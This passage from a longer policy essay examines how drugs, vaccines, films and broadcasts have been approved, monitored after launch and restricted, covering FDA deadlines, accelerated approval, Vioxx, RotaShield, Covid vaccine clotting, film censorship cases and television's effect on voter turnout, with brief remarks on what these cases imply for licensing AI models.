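The estimate of harm is weaker still, because it relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. An estimate based on a health plan's records implies that Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, caused the loss of more than 600,000 life-years. That one drug would turn the whole gain into a loss if the user fees were responsible for its approval, but nobody knows whether the FDA would have rejected it under the old system.

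Deadlines may also affect the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to leave the market later or receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. After the FDA found errors in their data, Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent had one of these problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent.

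Each group's percentage represents only about a dozen drugs, so a few mistakes in the data matter a good deal. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said many were also missing from the FDA's records. The comparison was also not randomised, and drugs with worrying data may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and again found that decisions clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suggest that hurried reviewers cut short the final stage, when the agency works out the label warnings and the plan for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reply that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative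 explanations. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the case against deadlines remains unproven. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that deadlines could do more good than harm, because patients gain from quicker decisions.

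After more than three decades of user fees, the size of their benefit is still uncertain, and it is open to dispute whether they do more good than harm. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary of an early version of the Philipson study, says that the evidence about the FDA's own policies is too poor to win approval for a drug.

### Approval on a substitute measure

In 1992 the FDA also introduced accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious conditions and meet a need that existing treatments do not. A company usually has to show that patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval it can instead use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers expect to predict such a benefit, such as tumour shrinkage. Doctors can see within months whether a tumour has shrunk, whereas a difference in survival may take years to appear. The trials are often small and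 have no comparison group. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial does not show the benefit.

The arrangement depends on how well the surrogate predicts the benefit, and in cancer it often predicts poorly. A tumour may shrink and grow back, or the side effects may shorten as many lives as the drug prolongs. A *JAMA* study by Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and colleagues, summarised in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of one drug. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still pending (RAPS, 2024). Only 20 of the 46, or 43 per cent, had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA converted nine others without that evidence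 (The Hospitalist, 2024).

The figure of 43 per cent counts the seven unresolved cases as failures. Of the 39 decided cases, 51 per cent had shown a benefit. Some of the rest may also have benefits that the trials were too small or too short to detect. But the FDA often does not ask for this kind of proof. Among 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, it relied on survival in 40 per cent and on the time before the disease progressed, itself a surrogate, in 44 per cent. Cliff pointed out that the agency gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or a drug withdrawn.

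Favorable results also tend to arrive sooner than disappointing ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugs with a survival benefit reached regular approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Large benefits show up sooner in a trial, and a company that expects a disappointing result has little reason to hurry because it can sell the drug in the meantime.

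Early access has nevertheless extended patients' lives. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020 and the roughly 179,000 patients who received the drugs early under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. They estimate that these patients gained 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average. The patients would have lost roughly this much if the FDA had waited for confirmatory trials.

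Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain in survival. More than half the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17 per cent received them for uses that were later withdrawn. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year. This figure ranged from about $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer. When Naci and colleagues could not tell which of several uses a prescription was for, they assigned it to one with a survival benefit, so the gain may be somewhat smaller than they estimate. An agency has to decide on each approval before it knows which ones will produce most of the gain.

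In December 2022, Congress tried to speed up confirmation that drugs given accelerated approval work. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before granting accelerated approval, and can withdraw a failed drug by a shorter procedure. The agency still grants accelerated approvals. The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM* (2026) reports one from September 2026, for a combination that includes iberdomide, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It is less clear how strict the agency will be. BioPharma Dive's *5 FDA decisions to watch in the third quarter of 2026* (2026) treated the coming rulings as a sign of how flexible the agency would be under new leadership.

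The 2022 changes also leave out most cancer approvals. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs in the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Companies do not have the same duty to confirm a drug's benefit after regular approval.

### How much error to tolerate

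Under accelerated approval, regulators accept weaker evidence when a disease is serious. For the same reason, Isakov and colleagues would allow an ineffective drug for pancreatic cancer a 27.9 per cent chance of passing, instead of the usual 2.5 per cent.

A simplified calculation shows why such a high figure can make sense. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, 50 of which work, in trials that would detect a working drug 80 per cent of the time under the usual standard.

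- **At 2.5 per cent**, 40 working drugs pass and 10 fail. About 1 useless drug passes.
- **At 27.9 per cent**, with trials of the same size, about 49 working drugs pass and 1 fails. About 14 useless drugs pass.

The looser standard approves about 9 more working drugs and about 13 more useless ones. It is the better choice if missing a working drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one. For patients who will soon die without treatment, missing a working drug does far more than 1.4 times as much harm. For a mild complaint with a good existing treatment, a new drug's side effects may easily outweigh its added benefit, and the standard should be stricter. Isakov and colleagues apply the same reasoning in a fuller model, which they also use to set the size of the trial and which accounts for the patients in it.

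The calculation assumes that companies would test the same 100 drugs under either standard. But if more than a quarter of useless drugs can pass, companies have more reason to test drugs that they do not believe in, and the proportion of working drugs falls. With 10 working drugs among the 100 instead of 50, the looser standard approves about 2 more working drugs and about 23 more useless ones. The calculation also leaves out money, which the Medicare figures suggest is a large omission. A looser standard for deadly diseases is easier to defend if companies have to keep testing after approval and the regulator withdraws the drugs that fail.

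### Why a regulator may delay without learning anything

*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) shows that a regulator may delay too much even when the public can see the victims of delay as clearly as those of a bad drug. In the simplest version of the model, the regulator knows how good or bad a drug could be but has no idea how likely either extreme is. The drug's true quality eventually becomes known whatever the regulator does, perhaps because another country has approved it. Critics then compare the decision with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and the regulator wants to minimize the worst criticism it could face.

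Suppose a drug will bring a benefit of 100 if it is good and a loss of 300 if it is bad. If the regulator approves it fully and it is bad, the error is 300. If the regulator refuses it and it is good, the error is 100. But the regulator can also approve it for a quarter of the market. The error is then 75 in either case, a quarter of 300 or three quarters of 100. In general, the share that minimises the worst error is

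(best value − value of the status quo) / (best value − worst value),

which here is 100 / 400.

Delaying approval has the same effect as restricting the market, because it denies the drug to the patients who fall ill first. If it will take four years to learn whether the drug is good or bad, the regulator in the example approves it after three, so patients get no better information from the wait. A regulator who put the chance of a bad drug at 10 per cent and cared about the average result would approve it at once, since the expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60.

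Malladi cites as evidence the FDA's review times, which ranged from a week to 82 months after companies had submitted all their results, even though the agency approved nearly every drug that got that far. The supervisor who delayed human insulin for the sake of appearances also fits the model.

A shortage of staff is a simpler explanation for part of the delay, since reviews became faster once user fees paid for more reviewers. A regulator with phase 3 results also has some idea of how likely harm is, so complete ignorance describes the situation with a new kind of technology better than it describes most drug reviews. Malladi's result is still a warning about staged release in general, because a restricted launch may protect the official who ordered it even if nobody learns anything from it.

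### What approval before sale depends on

Approval before sale suits medicines because they have features that may be missing from other technologies, including the AI models for which some people propose an equivalent of the FDA.

A medicine has a defined use. The FDA approved iberdomide, for example, only in combination with certain other drugs, for adults with multiple myeloma whose earlier treatment had included two particular types of medicine. Reviewers could therefore ask whether it helped those patients. When a product has thousands of possible uses, a trial of one reveals little about the rest.

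Researchers can also measure the outcome within a reasonable time, for example by counting deaths or asking patients about pain. When the outcome that matters takes years to appear, reviewers must either wait or rely on a substitute measure, and the record of cancer drugs shows how often substitutes can mislead them. The problem is worse if people disagree about what counts as harm.

Researchers also need a comparison group. They can give a drug to one patient and a placebo to another because the first patient's drug normally has no effect on the second. Vaccines are a partial exception, since they can also protect unvaccinated people. If a product changes how a whole population behaves, it also affects people who do not use it, so comparing them with users can miss much of the harm.

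Finally, the regulator must have the legal power to refuse a product, and the refusal must keep the product away from people. Kelsey's doubts kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but some doctors still tried it on their patients. Drugs have to be manufactured and shipped, so inspectors can find illegal supplies. A regulator has much less control over a product that anyone can copy, or that people can easily get from a country that allows it.

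## Finding harm after launch: the record of medicines

A few thousand patients take a drug in trials, but perhaps millions take it after approval, and some of its harms appear only then. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. They have done this for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how much harm the system finds and how late.

### Why trials miss harms

If a drug causes a reaction such as liver failure in one user in 10,000, even a phase 3 trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. The company can then truthfully report that it saw none.

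When a trial finds no cases of a reaction, statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how common the reaction could still be. If none of *n* people has it, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is roughly the rate at which a group of *n* people would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing no cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations had no complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients cannot rule out a death rate of 5 per cent. A company that has seen no liver failure among 3,000 patients cannot rule out a rate of one in 1,000. To rule out one in 10,000, it would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people and see no cases. According to The Hospitalist, most trials that decide an approval enrol fewer than 1,000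 patients and follow them for six months or less.

Trials also miss harms that often have other causes. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a heart attack each year without a drug, and 1.5 per cent have one with it. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group, researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks without the drug and 22 or 23 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Yet if ten million people took the drug for a year, it would cause 50,000 heart attacks.

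### From a doctor's suspicion to a withdrawal

Surveillance usually starts with spontaneous reports. A doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a drug caused an illness and tells the regulator or the manufacturer. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it to the FDA within 15 days, but reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors.

The regulator's analysts then look for reactions that turn up unusually often among the reports for one drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is

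[*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)],

where *a* is the number of reports of the reaction for this drug, *b* is the number of its other reports, and *c* and *d* are the same two numbers for all other drugs. If 20 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver failure, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports for other drugs, the ratio is 10 per cent divided by 1 per cent, or 10. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses typical criteria for a "signal", meaning a possible harm that deserves investigation. There must be at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and statistical tests showing that chance is an unlikely explanation.

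A high ratio does not measure risk, because analysts do not know how many people took the drug. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes the method as one that can generate hypotheses but cannot establish causes. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the drug in the example had received 800 more reports of upset stomachs, the same 20 cases of liver failure would give a ratio of only 2.

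Follow-up studies test the signal. In a case-control study, for instance, researchers find people who had liver failure, match them with similar people who did not, and compare how many in each group had been taking the drug. They use the difference to estimate how much the drug multiplies the risk. Researchers may also run a new randomised trial, which gives stronger evidence but takes longer.

Active surveillance, unlike spontaneous reporting, does not depend on somebody suspecting the drug, because analysts search the health records of everyone who took it. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them and send back summary results, so the agency learns how many people took a drug as well as how many became ill.

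The difference mattered for dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. Many reports of serious bleeding followed, but when analysts used the pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older treatment, they found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding with a new drug. Comparisons based on health records can also be misleading, because doctors choose which patients get which drug. A later FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted more carefully for differences between the groups, found that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the gut than warfarin and less in the brain.

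If the evidence holds up, the FDA can have the company change the label, add a boxed warning or limit who may prescribe the drug. It can also press the company to withdraw the drug or start proceedings to revoke its approval.

### How much the system finds, and when

Most suspected reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that had counted reactions directly and compared the counts with official reports. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported, and the median was still 85 per cent in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4 per cent appeared in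 the national reporting system.

Under-reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio less than these figures suggest. If doctors reported 6 per cent of every reaction to every drug, the ratio would be the same as with full reporting, although analysts would wait longer for enough cases. The ratio fails when doctors report some reactions far less than others, and they are least likely to report an illness with an obvious explanation other than the drug.

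*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often the whole system finds safety problems after approval. The study followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

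Only three of the 123 safety events were withdrawals. In the other cases the FDA judged that the medicine should stay on sale with better information, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. The count also depends on how hard the FDA looks for harm, because a dangerous drug that nobody investigates isn't counted.

The study is also relevant to the dispute over approval deadlines. Medicines approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other medicines, and those with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate. But medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. Fast review therefore does not seem dangerous in itself, perhaps because the FDA decides quickly when the evidence is clear.

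A more recent study of cancer drugs, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, or 69 per cent, had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This is higher than Downing and colleagues' figure because it includes ordinary new warnings on the label, which they left out. By their definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 per cent, had a safety event.

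The FDA also relies on companies to study their own drugs after approval. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, companies were legally required to do at least one such study for 88 per cent of the 110 new medicines approved from 2009 to 2012, and agreed to do at least one for 55 per cent. Companies often finish these studies late. Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues checked on more than 600 of them, for medicines approved in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed little more than half of the studies and had not started a fifth.

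### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in May 1999. It was supposed to cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. The Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), shows that an FDA reviewer had noted a theoretical risk to the heart before approval, but that the data were not enough to determine whether the risk was real.

The first strong evidence of harm from Vioxx came from a trial in which Merck gave about 8,000 patients either a high dose of the drug or an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck sent the FDA the results in June 2000. The heart attack rates were 0.5 per cent with Vioxx and 0.1 per cent with naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). Merck argued that Vioxx was harmless and that naproxen had protected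 the heart. To account for the fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford doctor, told senators that even aspirin prevents only about 20 to 35 per cent. But the trial had no placebo group, so its results could not directly refute Merck's explanation.

The FDA did not change the label until April 2002, 22 months after it received the results. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, admitted at the hearing that such a change normally takes several months at most. She said the agency had been gathering more data, including two trials in elderly patients that showed no extra heart risk compared with a placebo. In September 2004, another placebo-controlled trial, designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, showed that the drug nearly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew Vioxx within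 a week of getting the data, when about two million people were taking it. The company later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

Health records could probably have revealed the danger sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used British records to work out when a signal would first have appeared. A case-control study would have detected the risk after three years, and a case-crossover study after two, more than three years before the withdrawal. The case-crossover study compares each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use.

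That two-year figure may be too optimistic. When sales of a new drug are growing, people are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, so a case-crossover study can make even a harmless drug look dangerous. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a Danish study that corrected for such trends and found the signal after 18 months. But both teams knew which drug and which harm to look for, while a regulator in 2001 would have had to pick this signal out from many false ones.

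Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, gave senators two estimates in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. His study of patients in the Kaiser Permanente health plan implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The risks in Merck's trials implied 88,000 to 139,000. Graham thought 30 to 40 per cent of the people in the second estimate had died, and the Los Angeles Times (2004) used those percentages to calculate 26,000 to 55,600 deaths.

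Kweder replied that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a model, and noted that the same number of patients had died in each group of the naproxen trial. Merck's chief executive said the data did not permit any estimate, according to the Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*. KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published* reports that Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, called the figures "junk science".

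Doctors cannot tell which heart attacks a drug caused, so relying on a model is not a serious flaw in an estimate of Vioxx's toll. Any estimate has to multiply the years of use by the normal rate of heart attacks and by the added risk, and the added risk was uncertain. The published Kaiser study, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005), put the risk at the usual dose at 1.47 times that of a rival drug, with a plausible range from 0.99 to 2.17. At high doses it was 3.58 times, with a range from 1.27 to 10.11. In that study, 27 per cent of the heart cases were fatal. Applying that share to Graham's lower estimate gives about 7,600 deaths, roughly a seventh of the highest figure. The evidence supports a toll of tens of thousands of heart attacks in the United States, but the number of deaths is much less certain. These figures do not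 account for the stomach bleeding that Vioxx prevented.

Graham blamed the delay partly on the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided what to do about it later, so a safety scientist had to persuade officials that their own decision had been wrong. He also objected that the FDA wanted 95 per cent certainty before it would call a drug unsafe, and compared this to refusing to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80 per cent. But a lower standard produces more false alarms. If analysts test 1,000 drugs that don't cause a reaction, they will wrongly flag about 50 at 95 per cent certainty and 200 at 80 per cent. It would make sense to require less evidence for a warning than for a withdrawal, since an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than the loss of a useful drug.

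### Two vaccines

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had suffered intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with 1 of about 4,600 who received a placebo. Chance could easily have produced this difference, but the label mentioned the condition and health officials watched for it.

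By early July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by then, and 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by coincidence. Only 11 of the reported cases clearly fell within that week, so the reports did not exceed what chance would produce. But officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) knew that doctors report only some cases, and early results from follow-up studies suggested a higher risk. On 16 July, they recommended suspending use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. A larger CDC study later found that the risk was about 22 times the normal level from 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The vaccine caused roughly one case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants who received it.

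The withdrawal was easy to defend in the United States, where children rarely die of rotavirus. But worldwide the virus killed about one child in 300 before the age of five, and in poor countries it killed more than 400,000 children a year. Even if every case of intussusception had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved far more children there than it killed. Two replacements became widely available only in 2006, after trials of more than 60,000 infants each. About 30,000 infants in each trial received the vaccine, the number needed under the rule of three to rule out a risk of one in 10,000. Surveillance later showed that both replacements also cause intussusception, but more rarely, and regulators kept them in use.

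The clotting caused by two Covid-19 vaccines was rarer still. The vaccines, made by AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, both used a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells. Britain began using AstraZeneca's vaccine on 4 January 2021. By March, doctors in several European countries had seen recently vaccinated people who had both clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, and low counts of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March. On 7 April, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. It had reviewed 86 reports of clots in the brain or abdomen, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine.

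American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 13 April, after six cases in about 6.8 million doses. The pause gave them time to tell doctors not to treat these patients with heparin, the usual drug for clots, because it might make the condition worse. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. Britain kept using AstraZeneca's vaccine but offered people under 30 an alternative, because they faced little danger from Covid-19. Denmark stopped using both vaccines in its national programme. These governments had almost the same evidence but made different decisions, partly because their infection levels and supplies of other vaccines differed.

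### What made detection fast or slow

| Product | How common the harm is without the product | Usual delay before the harm | Launch to first official warning or pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | About 1 heart attack per 100 such patients a year | Disputed; weeks to more than a year | 35 months |
| RotaShield | About 1 case per 2,000 infants a year | 3 to 14 days | 10 months |
| Adenovirus Covid-19 vaccines | Almost unknown in this form | 1 to 4 weeks | About 2 months or less |

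The rarest harm was found fastest, and the most common took the longest to find. A doctor who sees a healthy young woman with a brain clot and a low platelet count looks for an unusual cause, but when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor has no reason to suspect the painkiller. Surveillance therefore works best for unusual harms that appear soon after use, and it can miss a much larger number of ordinary illnesses.

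Health services also gave the Covid-19 vaccines to millions of people within weeks, so rare cases of clotting accumulated quickly. A slower launch would have taken longer to reveal the clots, but it might still have injured fewer people, because fewer would have been vaccinated between the first cases and a decision.

Suppose a product injures one user in 100,000, and a regulator needs ten reported cases to notice. If every case is reported, about a million people will have used the product by then, however fast the launch. If 94 per cent of cases go unreported, the figure is nearly 17 million. If the regulator then takes two months to decide what to do, the delay adds about two injuries when the product reaches 100,000 new people a month, and about 100 when it reaches five million a month. A slow launch therefore helps most when regulators are slow to decide, and does little to help them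 notice a very rare harm.

All of this depends on knowing how many people use the product. Health services counted vaccine doses, so officials could compare the number of clots and bowel obstructions with the number expected by chance. Without such a count, 20 reports could mean that a product is seriously dangerous or just that many people use it. Most collections of AI incident reports have this weakness.

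Somebody also has to be responsible for reporting harms. American law requires doctors to report certain illnesses after vaccination, and requires drug companies to pass on serious reactions they hear about. But people can only report harms they recognise, which is why health records are so useful for detecting harms that are common illnesses, such as heart attacks.

Finally, an authority has to be able to act on what it learns. When the evidence against Vioxx arrived, the FDA had to negotiate the wording of the new label with Merck. The 2007 law that led to Sentinel also gave the agency power to order safety changes to labels and to require new studies after approval.

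## Broadcasting and film: licensing, censorship and staggered arrival

American officials who controlled films and broadcasts tried to protect morals and opinion, but they had no measure of success comparable to the injury counts available to drug regulators. Mass media still provide two kinds of evidence about staged release. First, state and city boards reviewed films before the public saw them, until the courts limited how they could do so. Second, television, and later the cable channel Fox News, reached some places years before others. Larger markets tended to come first, but accidents also affected the timing, so economists could compare similar places that received the broadcasts at different times.

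### Film boards and prior restraint

A 1913 Ohio law required distributors to submit every film to a board of censors and pay a fee before any theatre could screen it. The board passed only films it judged "moral, educational or amusing and harmless". The distributor Mutual Film argued that it should be free to show its films first and answer afterwards for any abuse, as a newspaper could. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). It called film exhibition "a business pure and simple", outside the free-speech guarantee in Ohio's constitution, and thought film was all the more capable of evil because it was attractive and drew children. The Court based this view on common sense and cited no measurement of harm.

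The boards kept this freedom for 37 years. In November 1950, New York's education department licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film, and a theatre in New York City showed it for about eight weeks. The department's governing board, the Regents, received hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against the film. Three Regents watched it and reported that there was a basis for calling it "sacrilegious". The full board agreed in February 1951 and had the licence rescinded.

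The handling of *The Miracle* resembled post-launch oversight, with a release, reports from the public, a review and a withdrawal, but the reports gave the Regents nothing further to investigate. When doctors report liver failure in people taking a drug, researchers can find out whether the drug caused it. People wrote letters saying that *The Miracle* offended them, and the Regents could only decide whose offence counted.

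In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the ban, now holding that the First Amendment protects films. It objected particularly to New York's use of prior restraint, which requires official permission before publication instead of punishing unlawful material afterwards. The Court said that a state could justify prior restraint only in exceptional cases, and that "sacrilegious" was so broad that a censor would end up favouring the most powerful religions. It left open whether a state could review films for obscenity, so the boards survived.

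Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, challenged what remained of the system. As Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland* recounts, he refused to submit *Revenge at Daybreak*, an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution, to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted him for showing it without a licence. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), reversed the conviction. It still allowed states to require advance review, but only with three safeguards:

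1. The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
3. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law had none of these. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor whose film it rejected had to sue and keep the film off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the distributor waited four months for a first ruling and six months to win on appeal. Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance under which officials could take 50 to 57 days before going to court.

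Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in all three reported cases, but distributors presumably appealed when they expected to win, so this does not mean that most of the board's decisions were wrong. The Supreme Court was more worried about the bans that nobody appealed. A distributor who could show a film in most of the country had little reason to fight a ban in one state, so a mistaken ban might never be noticed. Like the patients who miss out on a delayed drug, the people who would have watched the film had no occasion to complain.

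The *Freedman* rules require a film censor to prove its case quickly, whereas a drug company has to prove its case and wait while the FDA considers it. One justification for the difference is that a bad drug can kill, while the harm from a bad film is uncertain. Another is that officials who can hold back speech may use the power against opinions they dislike. Some people object to licensing AI models for the same reason.

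By 1965, only four states and a few cities still had active film censorship, so researchers could have looked for signs that it made a difference, for example by comparing juvenile crime on either side of a state border. No such comparison appears in the Court's opinions in the three cases. Maryland rewrote its law to meet the new rules and kept its board until 1981.

### Licences for broadcasters

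Broadcasting had a separate system because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission that could license a station only if doing so served the public interest. The act prohibited the commission from censoring programmes, but licences lasted at most three years, and the commission could consider a station's past conduct when the owner applied for renewal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over licensing in 1934.

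John Brinkley, who owned a radio station in Kansas, read out listeners' letters about their symptoms on air and prescribed medicines to people he had never examined. The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the station's licence in 1930. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year, reasoning that judging a station on its past broadcasts was not censorship.

A licence that expires gives the authority a regular chance to stop a harmful service, judging it by what it has done. It can also make owners cautious about offending the authority, since they stand to lose the whole station. The "public interest" standard is also hardly more precise than Ohio's "harmless".

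### The television freeze

The FCC authorised commercial television in July 1941, but the government soon banned the construction of new stations to save materials for the war. More than 100 stations received licences between 1946 and 1948. The FCC then realised that it had placed stations on the same frequencies too close together, and it stopped issuing licences from September 1948 until April 1952 while it redrew the frequency plan. Some cities therefore had television years before others.

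Television's staggered arrival created a natural experiment, in which chance or administrative accident exposes some people and not others, so researchers can estimate effects. If turnout falls by 3 percentage points in counties that have just received television and by 1 point in similar counties without it, television probably accounts for the other 2 points. Economists later used Facebook's spread across colleges in a similar way.

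Counties that got television early were not always similar to those that got it later, because television came first to the largest and richest cities. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, dealt with this partly by allowing turnout to follow a different path over time in counties with different populations, incomes and past turnout. He also used the fact that signals travelled roughly 100 miles. Newton County in Indiana had no sizeable towns and only 27 people per square mile, but it got television early because it was near Chicago. He could compare counties like this with equally rural ones too far from a big city to receive a signal.

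Television also spread fast enough to have a visible effect. In many areas, the share of households with a set rose from nothing to 70 per cent in about five years, and by 1950 the average household with a set watched for more than four and a half hours a day.

### Fewer voters

Gentzkow found that television reduced voting, although some people in broadcasting had expected it to strengthen democracy. Sig Mickelson of CBS, for example, had predicted an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". In midterm elections, when Americans vote for Congress but not for president, turnout fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each year that a county had television. The effect in presidential years was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. When Gentzkow divided the counties into thirds by each of six characteristics, including population and income, the estimated effect was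 negative in all 18 groups and statistically significant in 17.

His explanation is that people gave up newspapers and radio, which carried more political news than television. Until 1963 the main evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and local stations devoted most of their news to sport and weather. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Television's effect on midterm turnout was also larger where one station's area contained many congressional districts, since the station could not cover every race. This is good evidence for the explanation, although the survey answers did not show the same pattern.

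The size of the total effect is much less certain than its direction. Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that by 1970 television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 percentage points, about half the decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable versions of his model give 4.1 and 9.5 points, and he advises "a great deal of caution" about the size.

Television can also increase turnout. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) found this effect for public broadcasting in Norway, using the spread of television across the country in the 1960s and 1970s, which depended mostly on geography. The effect therefore seems to depend on what stations broadcast and what people stop reading or listening to. A country that applied the American conclusion to itself could have got the direction of the effect wrong.

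### No sign of harm to children's learning

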